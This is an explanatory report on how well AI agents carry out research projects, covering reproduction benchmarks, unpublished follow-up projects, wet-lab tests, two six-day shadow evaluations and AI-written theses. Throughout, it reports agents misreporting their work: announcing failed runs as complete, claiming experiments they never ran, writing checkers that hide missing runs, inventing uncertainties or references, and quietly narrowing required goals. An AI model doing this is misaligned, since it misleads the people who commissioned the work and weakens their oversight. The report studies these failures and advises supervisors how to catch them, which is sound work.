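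| Terminal-Bench Science | Complete a workflow from real research | 10%, then 65% | Claude Opus 4.8, then GPT-6 Astra, both 2026 |

Scores have risen steeply on every test that someone has repeated with newer models. CORE-Bench's organisers have declared it solved. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for PaperBench, so its comparison between models and people applies to models that are long out of date.

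Human researchers often fail to reproduce papers too. In a 2018 study cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers requested the data and code behind 204 articles in *Science* and reproduced about a quarter of them. In another study, a researcher tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from the text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. Some of the agents' failures are therefore probably due to the papers.

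NatureBench is the most informative of these tests for a prospective thesis, because the agent has to find its own method. The agent gets the data and the task from a paper in a Nature journal, and has four hours and at most one graphics chip to work with. A hidden program then scores its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 beat the published result by more than 10% on 17.8% of the 90 tasks, and its median result was less than 1% below the published one.

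Agents did not benefit much from knowing the published method. Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the published result on 33 tasks without seeing the paper. With the paper and instructions to follow its method faithfully, it came within 5% of the result or better on 30. A faithful reproduction may need more than four hours of computing, whereas an agent that is free to choose can pick a method that needs less. Across ten of the agents, the most common route to success was to turn the scientific problem into a standard prediction problem. This approach can score well, but a biologist may learn little about the cells from it.

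Agents often don't report their failures. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe another 2026 benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best systems finished 20. In the Claude Code runs, which used ten different models, the agent ended three quarters of the failed runs with a message that the work was complete. Without a hidden scoring program, the person who commissioned the work would have only that message to judge it by.

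### Following up a scientist's own idea

A harder test is to give an agent a question that nobody has answered yet. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 they collected can all be done using only a computer and cover fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. About half are exploratory, so the agent has to decide what experiment would settle the question. One example is finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

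The scientists also specified what a successful paper must contain, and the agents saw all these conditions in advance. The agents received the original paper, its code and its data, could use the internet and had no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the software restarted it up to five times so it could review its work. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, producing 135 papers.

None of the papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done. Results for four of the models show that this is changing quickly.

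| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check, of 15 | Share of the scientists' conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |

The result of zero passes out of 135 papers makes the agents look worse than they are. A paper fails if it misses a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked a required file or record, such as a plan dated before the final evaluation. Many good human papers would fail on that. If a paper only has to meet 90% of the scientist's conditions for success, Astra passes on four of the 15 projects. Nobody has carried out these projects by hand, so we don't know whether every target is achievable or how a doctoral student would have scored.

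However, 83 papers missed a scientific target, which is more serious than a missing file. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, and Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that models favour their own output, so Astra's lead may be slightly inflated.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings each, but its program scheduled only one of the settings. It then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the same program. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and the four missing runs went unnoticed. A checker based on the original plan would have found them.

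In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway instead of trying another approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that worked on the questions of two unpublished papers. A reader can at least find the shortfall in the text.

Other failures are visible only outside the text. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs by models that predate GPT-6 Astra, on tasks from seven sciences, and identified 45 kinds of failure. It also compared two AI judges with human experts on 50 of the runs. One judge read only the transcript of each run and found 64% of the failures that the experts had found. The other could also open the code, logs and data files and found 81%, though it also had more detailed instructions. Anyone who commissions an empirical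 study from an agent should therefore ask for these files along with the paper and check at least a few of the reported numbers against them.

### A semester of galaxy research

AI research also has problems when people direct it. In autumn 2025, seven first-year doctoral students at the University of Arizona used language models to attempt original research on galaxies, which most of them did not specialise in. The students chose the questions with the models' help, had the models write code and find data, and checked the output. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven finished a draft paper with new results on an unanswered question, but none of the drafts was ready to submit to a journal. About half of the students thought the models had saved them time.

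One student simulating a clump of dark matter flying past kept getting physically impossible results. ChatGPT and Gemini could not find the cause. The student eventually worked out that the models had taken parameters for the Milky Way's gravitational field from two incompatible papers. Each number was correct in its own paper, so checking it against its source would not have revealed the mistake.

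In another project, a student asked the model for measurements of the chemical composition of gas clouds, with their uncertainties. No uncertainties had been published, so the model often made them up by taking 10% of each value. An invented uncertainty looks like a real one and affects every later calculation that uses it. Readers can sometimes spot these inventions because real uncertainties are rarely the same percentage of every measurement.

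Models also caught mistakes. One student uploaded a plot of how the energy and angular momentum of a triple star changed over time, and ChatGPT recognised that the changes were unphysical and that an equation in the code was wrong. A program doesn't make this kind of check by itself, and it requires some knowledge of physics.

The class had no comparison group, and most students used the models for only five to ten hours. The models are also more than a year old, and current agents with better tools can probably do more of the technical tasks they failed at, such as downloading data from online archives. Inventing an uncertainty is a different kind of failure, because the correct answer was that the data did not exist.

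### What laboratories, archives and fieldwork add

All the work so far in this section took place on a computer. In a laboratory, the data start as a smear on a gel or a dish of bacterial colonies that somebody has to interpret. On 6 November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which agents have to interpret gels, colony plates, microscope images and instrument readings. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article, the tasks come from real experiments, and OpenAI built the benchmark with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes.

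Everyday lab results are messier than the ones in journals. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for papers, so they may leave out the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol at everyday wet-lab tasks, but that models still fall short in some areas.

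After interpreting a result, a researcher has to decide what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, built 20 tasks from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an AI agent sees everything the laboratory knew at the time and has to choose the next step. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. Both models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

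A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge but had trouble recognising which part of it mattered. The scores need careful interpretation, though, because Reilly and colleagues reworked tasks that turned out to be too easy, which lowers the scores. They also graded answers against what the laboratory actually decided, even though another experiment might sometimes have been just as good.

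Models have done much better in laboratories when the goal was to improve a number. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient over several rounds of experiments. In February 2026, when GPT-5 was already an old model, it worked with Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory and cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

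These projects are more like a mathematical search than like the hip surgery study. Each experiment returns a measurement that shows whether the last change helped, so a bad idea wastes one round and does little other harm. A laboratory project is therefore a good choice for an agent if the measurement is trustworthy and is what the researcher cares about, and if a robot or a technician can repeat the experiment cheaply.

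Many experiments also depend on skills that people learn through practice, such as recognising unhealthy cells, and written instructions teach these only partly. Incorrect information is another obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a 2025 study in which language models had failed to make beginners better at laboratory work. They found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Some of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was therefore a lack of correct information, which better models can provide.

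Fieldwork and archival research require access, trust and time, which better models don't provide by themselves. A historian may have to travel to a collection that nobody has scanned and persuade the archivist to bring up uncatalogued boxes. An anthropologist needs permission from an ethics committee and the trust of the people they interview. An ecologist who studies how a meadow recovers from drought has to wait for the next summer, however fast the analysis is.

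An agent can help plan this work and analyse the results, but somebody has to collect the observations and record how they did it. That person also knows things that aren't in the data file, such as which sensor got wet or which patients the physiotherapists skipped. If an agent does the analysis, they should write these things down for it, and read its description of the data before its conclusions.

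## Keeping a project on course for days

Unlike a single experiment, a research project that lasts several days requires an agent to remember its plan and instructions, divide its time and money sensibly, and give up approaches that aren't working. The most detailed test of these abilities appeared in August 2026 and gave agents six days on each of two open research questions. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help and reported their results honestly. But they dropped their best ideas within hours and spent the remaining days refining weak papers. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with the newer ones.

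### How an agent remembers what it is doing

A language model learns nothing permanent while it works, so apart from its training, it can use only what is in its context window. Every command, error message and table of results takes up part of the window, so an agent that runs hundreds of experiments will eventually fill even a window of 1 million tokens.

When the context window is nearly full, the scaffold usually has the model summarise the work so far, clears the window and lets the model continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. It lets the agent run for as long as the budget allows, but the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. Suppose an agent tries a method on 40 examples and gets a poor result. If the summary mentions the result but not the sample size, the agent will have no reason to retry the method on a larger sample.

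Small losses add up because the model writes each summary partly from the previous one. If an instruction had a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20. Nobody has measured the real rate, but such losses could cause an agent to break a rule on Thursday that it followed on Monday.

Agents can avoid some of these losses by keeping notes in files. The text of a file stays exact, but the agent has to write down the right things and consult them. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent had a plan to consult and still made up its experiment settings. Notes also don't guarantee that an agent learns from experience. In a test by Epoch AI, models including Claude Opus 4.8 could write down the lessons they drew from a complicated board game, but they played no better after 30 attempts.

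Another way to save space in the main agent's context window is to use helper agents. The main agent might ask a helper to read 50 papers, which fill the helper's own window, and send back a page. The agents that worked on the zeta function used 31 million tokens in total, too many for one window, but each used about half a million on average, which fits.

When a main agent delegates a question to a helper, the helper may not have information about why the answer is needed. The main agent can't easily tell a careful report from an invented one, because it doesn't have the material the helper worked from. Adding more agents does not always improve results. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which teams of agents did worse than their best member.

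### Two questions without published answers

A shadow evaluation gives an agent the research question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues ran shadow evaluations on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Those papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets large enough for an agent to answer them.

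One question came from a team at the UK AI Security Institute and was about the personalities of language models. Extra training on selected text can make a model more cheerful or more cautious by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The agent had to find out whether such changes work like coordinates, so that a developer could measure a model's personality and adjust one trait at a time. It also had to test whether adjusting a trait affects behaviour the training did not target.

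The other question, from researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables. Given past patients' records and diagnoses, for example, such a model can predict the diagnoses of new patients. If the new patients differ from the old ones, its accuracy may drop without warning, and the true diagnoses may not be available for months. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly, such as when a hospital switches to different units. The alarm also had to use a property specific to this type of model.

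Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had its own computer, web access, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for graphics chips. Each could start helpers, keep a research log and check its remaining time and money at any point. One helper acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished PDF and the conference's review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

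In earlier trial runs, agents committed to an approach too quickly. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the agents not to start writing for the first 48 hours unless a helper judged that they had explored enough.

People intervened three times: to fix a bug that crashed the scaffold, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. None of this was scientific input, so the work counts as autonomous.

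### Six days on the TabPFN alarm

The TabPFN agent started with six ideas for building an alarm from the model's internal workings. They resembled the human team's first ideas. The agent tried the most ambitious first, and tested each on small datasets in which it had created the changes artificially. By hour 14, with more than 100 hours left, it had rejected all six.

Then it changed the goal from building an alarm that uses the model's internals to arguing that no such alarm can beat simpler ones. It kept exploring into the second day, but it had settled on this main finding 40 hours earlier than planned.

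Much of the work that followed was engineering and revision. Four rented machines kept crashing until the agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem. It sent its first draft to the AI reviewers and went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a "Weak Reject". When it repeated the experiments on a second model for tables, the new results seemed to overturn the negative finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

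The agent declared the work finished three and a half hours before the original deadline. Its completion report included a "Weak Reject" rating for the paper and a list of what the agent would do with more time, so Kirgis and colleagues gave it another day. It submitted the final version two hours before the new deadline. The last AI review was another "Weak Reject", and the agent still had 59% of its $3,000 left.

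Viet Nguyen, lead author on the human paper, gave the agent's paper 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject", and was certain of that score. Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tested a few signals and concluded that no signal could work. In Nguyen's experience the signals it tried do fail, so the experiments pointed in the right direction, but they supported a much narrower claim than the one in the paper.

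The paper also proposed an alarm that does not use the model's internals. Nguyen recognised it as either an existing method or part of one. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The agent working on personalities did much the same. It planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first had given some positive results. It also aimed to show that adjusting a trait carries over to untrained behaviour, but dropped this after one early test found no effect. A fair comparison with a rival method later overturned the paper's main claim. The agent spent nine hours of its extra day testing a new method, which also failed.

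David Africa, who co-wrote the human paper, gave the result 2 out of 6. The agent had picked five traits by hand, trained the model on text typical of each trait, and then measured success mainly by counting words typical of that trait. As Africa pointed out, this is partly circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words whether or not anything deeper has changed.

### Five failure modes and their traces in the logs

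Kirgis and colleagues attribute both rejections to five failure modes: poor judgment about what makes a result publishable, a lack of creative problem solving, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift, in which agents follow their instructions less and less as a run goes on.

The agents' poor judgment shows most clearly in the log entries where they reject ideas. They treated small tests on artificial or hand-picked data as decisive. The TabPFN agent didn't use data with real changes until its last experiments, which it ran to confirm what it had already concluded. Both agents also put too much weight on the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They cited this recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers disagreed.

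The agents got plenty of good criticism but didn't use it creatively. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts raised later. One wrote of the TabPFN paper that failing with six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is also Nguyen's main objection. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats when they could have run a larger experiment or framed the question differently. In the personality paper, the agent ended up spending 40 lines arguing with hypothetical reviewers. Africa noticed that the agent replaced each hypothesis it gave up with a more limited and duller one. The agents struggled partly because the reviews listed serious flaws next to many minor ones, and they gave both similar weight.

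Even without a new idea, researchers can recognise that an approach has failed and go back to exploring. The agents did this only on a small scale, by rerunning experiments and adding checks. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, yet neither agent started over. They could have given the question to a new helper without telling it about the failed attempts. They used helpers constantly for other jobs but rarely for this.

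Lee and colleagues found the same weakness when agents followed up scientists' own ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, developed a method that did better than the existing one when fitted to 80% of the data but worse when fitted to all of it. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that the method also did worse on all three new materials it was supposed to transfer to, but wrote the paper anyway. In 21 of the 64 logs that Lee and colleagues read, agents replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal, as the TabPFN agent did when it gave up on building the alarm. Human researchers do this too, sometimes for good reasons, but the person who commissioned the project should hear about it when it happens.

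The agents' unused time and money are harder to explain, because they checked their budgets often. The personality agent spent just over a third of its money. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The unused budgets matter because these papers fell short of the agents' own standard.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human writing how long work takes, and don't account for how much faster they are. A tired doctoral student may reasonably stop seven hours before a deadline, but an agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

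Instruction drift is the easiest failure to verify. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text, and both papers ran onto a tenth, which would have been enough for rejection without review. Both abstracts also exceeded the length limit. Each agent had one $60 credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, and one agent never used it. The agents acknowledged the rule about exploration time early on, then ignored it.

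Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction for much of this. That explanation is plausible for the page limit, which an agent reads at the beginning and needs at the end. It is less convincing for exploration time, because the personality agent stopped exploring after only five hours, which left little time to forget anything.

### What the agents did well

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. Of the eleven who answered a question about what might go wrong, nine expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but no agent did. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of GPU time, sent drafts to reviewing websites through a browser and collected the reviews from their email accounts. They overcame every technical obstacle except the bug in OpenClaw. They also wrote a single script that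 reproduces all the results, although the files around it were badly disorganized.

The literature reviews impressed both experts, and both found something interesting in the results. The best example comes from the personality run. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers does not have this effect. Africa knew of no public paper with this finding and considered it significant, mainly because it contradicts what researchers expect. A human supervisor who saw this result in the log might well have told the agent to build the paper around it.

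Seven of the eleven collaborators expected the agents to select or manipulate results to make them look better. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and the raw record of model calls and found no sign of this. The agents started with appealing claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. In five cases a helper invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent noticed each time, so none of these results reached the final draft. There was one security lapse, when an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's shared files.

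This good record is surprising given Lee and colleagues' results. They tested Claude Opus 4.8, among other models, and all 15 of its papers failed the integrity check. Nine claimed work that the agent had not done.

The scaffold probably explains part of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to double-check its helpers, and their setup supplied reviews throughout the run. The two tests also used different criteria. Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any reported number that contradicted the records, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for deliberate attempts to make a conclusion more attractive. A paper can contain many careless errors without any such attempt, so an agent that behaves honestly in one scaffold may still write inaccurate papers in another.

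### How far two rejections can be trusted

Two papers are a very small sample. In the survey, the median estimate of an agent's chance of producing an acceptable paper was 30%. If that estimate were correct, two agents would both fail 49% of the time, so the rejections alone are weak evidence against it. The scores and logs are more informative, because neither paper came close to acceptance and both agents made the same kinds of mistake, which also appeared in the trial runs and in many of Lee and colleagues' projects. But the questions were hard and came from a leading conference, and agents might do better at the incremental questions that many theses address.

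The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. One reviewer wrote, in a side comment they would have left out of a formal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An outside reviewer would not have judged it by that standard. However, the AI reviewer never accepted the papers either, although it was given only the PDF and had no competing answer of its own.

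The AI reviewer was milder than the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that it was too lenient, but the experts may also have been too harsh. Since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

A conflict between the OpenClaw scaffold and Anthropic's models crashed the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personality run. After each crash, the scaffold restarted the agent with a short note about the error and a pointer to its files, but the agent lost the context it had built up. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the crashes mattered much, because the two runs failed in the same ways despite the different number of crashes. This is weak evidence, since there were only two runs.

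Cong Lu, who co-created a system called the AI Scientist, raises a broader version of this objection in Nature's *AI isn't ready to research itself* (2026). Lu thinks that the agents had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would easily have solved some of the problems. Lu is surely right about the page limit, since a short program can count pages and reject a paper that is too long. It is harder to see how software could make an agent choose a more convincing experiment. After the trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example without fixing the main problems.

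The agents' instructions also required them to write a paper, so an agent that had run out of ideas could only write up a negative result. This may explain why the TabPFN agent wrote the paper it did, but not why it stopped looking for alternatives with more than 100 hours left. A fairer test would let an agent report that it has no answer worth publishing, since that is sometimes the correct conclusion.

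Six days is also much less time than the human authors had. More time alone would probably not have changed the result, because the agents left much of their money and time unused.

The team's own views could have influenced the design and the reading of the logs. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the two senior members acknowledge that they are known for the view that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. The team spent over a hundred hours on the logs, and people who expect to find poor judgment may see it more readily.

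Kapoor and Narayanan took reasonable precautions. They collected predictions beforehand, extended the deadline, included collaborators who disagreed with them and published the experts' reviews. Some of those collaborators interpret the failures differently, for instance as an inability to let go of an early conclusion rather than a lack of creativity. For future tests, Kapoor and Narayanan want opponents of their view on the core team. The most important facts here, such as when an agent dropped an idea and how much money it left unspent, depend little on anyone's opinions.

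### A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models

To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. This setup addressed two of them. The agent read its instructions from a file at every turn, so they could not disappear in a summary. If it stopped while it still had time and money, the scaffold restarted it with a fresh review of its draft.

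The agent now made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It had already spent most of the money trying out different hypotheses by the time it began to test one on a larger scale, and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Its experiments were again too small, the paper contained nothing substantially new, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

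Some things improved. The agent found a dataset with real changes, which the first agent had barely used, wrote down its hypotheses before testing them, and honestly reported a negative result.

The two runs suggest that the problem is poor planning rather than underspending. A scaffold that forbids early stopping gets an agent to spend its budget, but the agent still has to work out how much to save for the decisive experiment. There was only one run with this scaffold, however, and Kirgis and colleagues report no score from Nguyen for it.

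They planned to continue with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so they were asking for special access. All three models are now out of date, and results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be more useful.

The closest evidence so far on newer models comes from Lee and colleagues' October test, in which even GPT-6 Astra fell short on every project. The agents worked for an average of 14 hours per paper. Among projects by the same agent, longer runs scored no better than shorter ones, although harder projects may take longer, which could hide some benefit from the extra time.

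Two evaluations from November suggest that AI systems still can't do all of a researcher's work, though neither tests a week of open-ended research. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely, but was not certain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

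Agents can keep working productively for days when the goal is fixed and they can check their progress. OpenAI's agents worked on the fluid equations for 88 hours, and the agents at Purdue produced theoretical results over several weeks. When an agent is trying to prove a theorem, it is clear that the work isn't finished until there is a proof, whereas the TabPFN agent could declare success by changing what it was trying to show.

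### Warning signs during a run

A supervisor can spot most of these failures in time to correct them, but only by checking the log, the budget and successive drafts. The agent's progress messages are not enough, because agents often report that failed work is complete.

| Failure | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment | The log entry that rejects an idea | The test used few examples, or artificial or hand-picked ones |
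| Uncreative response to criticism | Two successive drafts and the review between them | The claims have shrunk and the caveats have grown, but the main experiment is the same |
| No backtracking | The list of approaches tried, with dates | Reviews keep raising the same basic objection, and the newest approach is days old |
| Poor use of resources | The shares of time and money used so far | One share is far ahead of the other, or the agent stops while its own reviewer still rejects the paper |
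| Instruction drift | The original instructions | The agent misstates a rule when asked, or a draft breaks a limit that anyone can count |

The first check should come early. The personality agent stopped exploring after five hours and the TabPFN agent had rejected all its ideas after 14, so a supervisor who first checked after a day would have found the important decisions already made. It would be safer to tell the agent at the start to pause before dropping any idea and report how large the test was and what result would have led it to keep the idea. If the test was too small to detect a real effect, the supervisor can ask for a larger one before the idea disappears from the agent's notes.

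A supervisor should plan how an agent spends its budget as well as cap the total. For example, the supervisor could reserve half the budget for the main experiment and the writing, and release it only when the agent has explained what question that experiment will answer. GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached the reserved half after about a day. If an agent spends too little, the supervisor could ask what it would do with the remaining money. The TabPFN agent had a list of next steps ready when it stopped.

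When an agent is stuck, the supervisor can start a new one with the question, the data and the original instructions, but without the failed drafts. The supervisor should include the old agent's list of rejected ideas only if it lists the size of each test. Otherwise, the new agent may mistake weak results for firm ones.

Sometimes much less is enough, as when Sumner told Claude to try again on the Riemann hypothesis. Telling an agent which experiment to run would make the project directed, as most doctoral projects are.

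## Writing it up at full length

An agent that has kept a project on course still has to write up the results so that other people can follow them. AI can produce enough pages, as one tool showed by writing a 400-page dissertation as early as 2025. Sustaining one argument over that length is harder, and the early attempts at a thesis did not show that AI could do it. Current models can take in far more text at once, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that even an outstanding AI result can be written in a way that hardly anybody can read.

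### How an agent writes a long text

The model usually starts with an outline that gives the purpose and approximate length of each chapter. The scaffold then prompts the model to write one section at a time, with the outline, the relevant results and some of the earlier text in the context window. When the draft is complete, the model or a helper agent reads it, lists its faults and rewrites the affected sections.

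Older models had to work in sections because they gave short replies. Current models can write almost a whole thesis in one reply, but they still benefit from dividing the work. A model writes a reply one token at a time and cannot go back to fix page 3 if it discovers an error there while writing page 80. Working in sections lets it make corrections before continuing, and leaves room in the context window for the data and logs behind each chapter.

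A model may write each section of a thesis without seeing the rest, which leads to repetition. For example, if the context window holds only a summary of chapter 2, and the summary doesn't list the terms that chapter explained, the model explains them again in chapter 5.

Contradictions do more harm. In the invented study of 1,000 hip surgery patients, the agent might exclude 60 in chapter 3 because they moved to another hospital. If the outline still lists 1,000, the agent may calculate the percentages in chapter 6 from the wrong total, although each chapter looks fine by itself. A thesis with ten chapters has 45 pairs of chapters that could contradict each other, whereas a paper with three sections has only three.

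A long text can also lose its emphasis, which is harder to spot because no single sentence is wrong. Outlines tend to give chapters similar lengths, and when a model writes up a minor check with little else in its context window, nothing there indicates that the check is minor. A test of whether the day of the week affected the operation may then get twelve pages, as many as the main finding. Even a short paper by Trehan and Chopra's agent had this problem and read like a list of experiments.

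Larger context windows should help most with contradictions. A whole thesis now fits easily into the window, so the model can compare all the chapters if somebody asks it to. Keeping the definitions, sample sizes and main results in one file, and copying the numbers for every chapter from there, also helps. Restoring the emphasis is harder because it means cutting some chapters and reorganising others. The agents that worked for six days on open research questions mostly responded to criticism with smaller changes, such as extra caveats.

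A reader can test whether a thesis has one argument by summarising each chapter in a sentence and rearranging the summaries. If chapters 4 and 5 could swap places with only a few changes to the cross-references, neither depends on the other. This is fine for two parallel case studies, but if most chapters could be swapped this way, the thesis is a collection of separate reports.

### Attempts at a thesis

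In early 2025, Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University spent four days getting OpenAI's Deep Research to research and write a complete PhD dissertation. It produced 400 pages, and Maynard wrote in *Can AI write your PhD dissertation for you?* that the result "blew me away" despite its flaws. This was his first impression while he was still formatting the text, not an examiner's verdict. Kucharski tested the same tool and found its literature search thin, so the dissertation's length doesn't show that its research was thorough.

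*Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's Thesis*, a Norwegian study published in July 2025, looked more closely at the quality of the text. Joranger, Lafontan and Brevik had ChatGPT write two papers like those that students on their master's programme submit to graduate. They used the models GPT-4o and o1 in late 2024 and asked for one chapter at a time. ChatGPT also made up seven interviews about mentoring as data for one paper and a numerical dataset for the other. Each paper took a few hours to write, but preparing the numerical data took another 16 hours.

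Both papers had serious faults. In the interview paper, the analysis was superficial, some quotations overlapped, and 7 of the 11 references were probably invented. In the statistical paper, 9 of 28 correlations were wrong. Joranger and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to repeat the main analysis with a method that gives more reliable margins of error when data are unevenly scattered. It presented a table of supposedly new results that was identical to the old one.

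The three researchers, who examine master's theses, nevertheless judged that both papers would pass as work of medium quality. They doubted that the interview paper would pass if examiners discovered its invented references, but thought the other paper could still pass with a lower grade if examiners found its errors. Examiners at their university do not normally redo a student's calculations. An examiner who recalculated five randomly chosen correlations would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one error.

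This was a lenient test, because the people who made the papers also judged them. The study is also weak evidence about today's models, and weaker still about long texts, because the longer paper had 4,529 words, less than a twentieth of a 100,000-word thesis. It mainly shows that a plausible text can satisfy examiners who read it without checking the data and the references.

*Dissertation in a day* (Mishra, 2026) describes an attempt from March 2026 that went further with the research than with the writing. Mishra used Claude to analyse 264 episodes of an education webinar, about 2.6 million words of speech. Claude downloaded and cleaned the transcripts, then drew up a list of themes from each of two random samples of 50 episodes. It scored every episode for 12 themes by counting weighted keywords, and built a website to display the results. A friend of Mishra's called this a dissertation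 done over a weekend.

Mishra did not quite agree, pointing out that a dissertation also takes years because understanding grows slowly, through seminars, criticism and dead ends. Mishra, who had co-hosted the webinar for six years, also directed the work closely, deciding how many themes there should be and whether "pandemic" and "crisis" were the same one. Nine of 11 themes matched across the two samples, which Mishra counts as a form of reliability. But Claude produced both lists, so some of the match may reflect the model's tendencies rather than the webinar. The project produced an analysis, a website and an open archive, but not a written thesis.

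The agents at Purdue, which mostly ran on models from the autumn of 2026, wrote much more. Their potential papers on mixed-integer nonlinear programming average about 43 pages each. Many universities accept a set of papers as a thesis if the candidate adds a commentary that connects them into one investigation. This is probably the most realistic format for a thesis from today's agents, because each paper is short enough to check separately and a person can write the commentary.

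### The Riemann proof as a text

The most extreme example of a correct but almost unreadable result comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page announcement but no paper. He said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that it would be inappropriate to post a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop.'"

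Three days later, Alpöge apologised and said the page count had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take about five years to read at 50 pages every working day. Landymore also quotes Alpöge's explanation, "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway", and his guess that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary. *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he also admitted the code was full of garbage. Lean had already checked the proof, so none of this affects its validity.

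Some of the length comes simply from proving known theorems. A paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but Alpöge's code builds directly only on Lean's shared library, so it must also prove any that the library lacks. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Much of the code therefore presumably formalizes mathematics that specialists already know.

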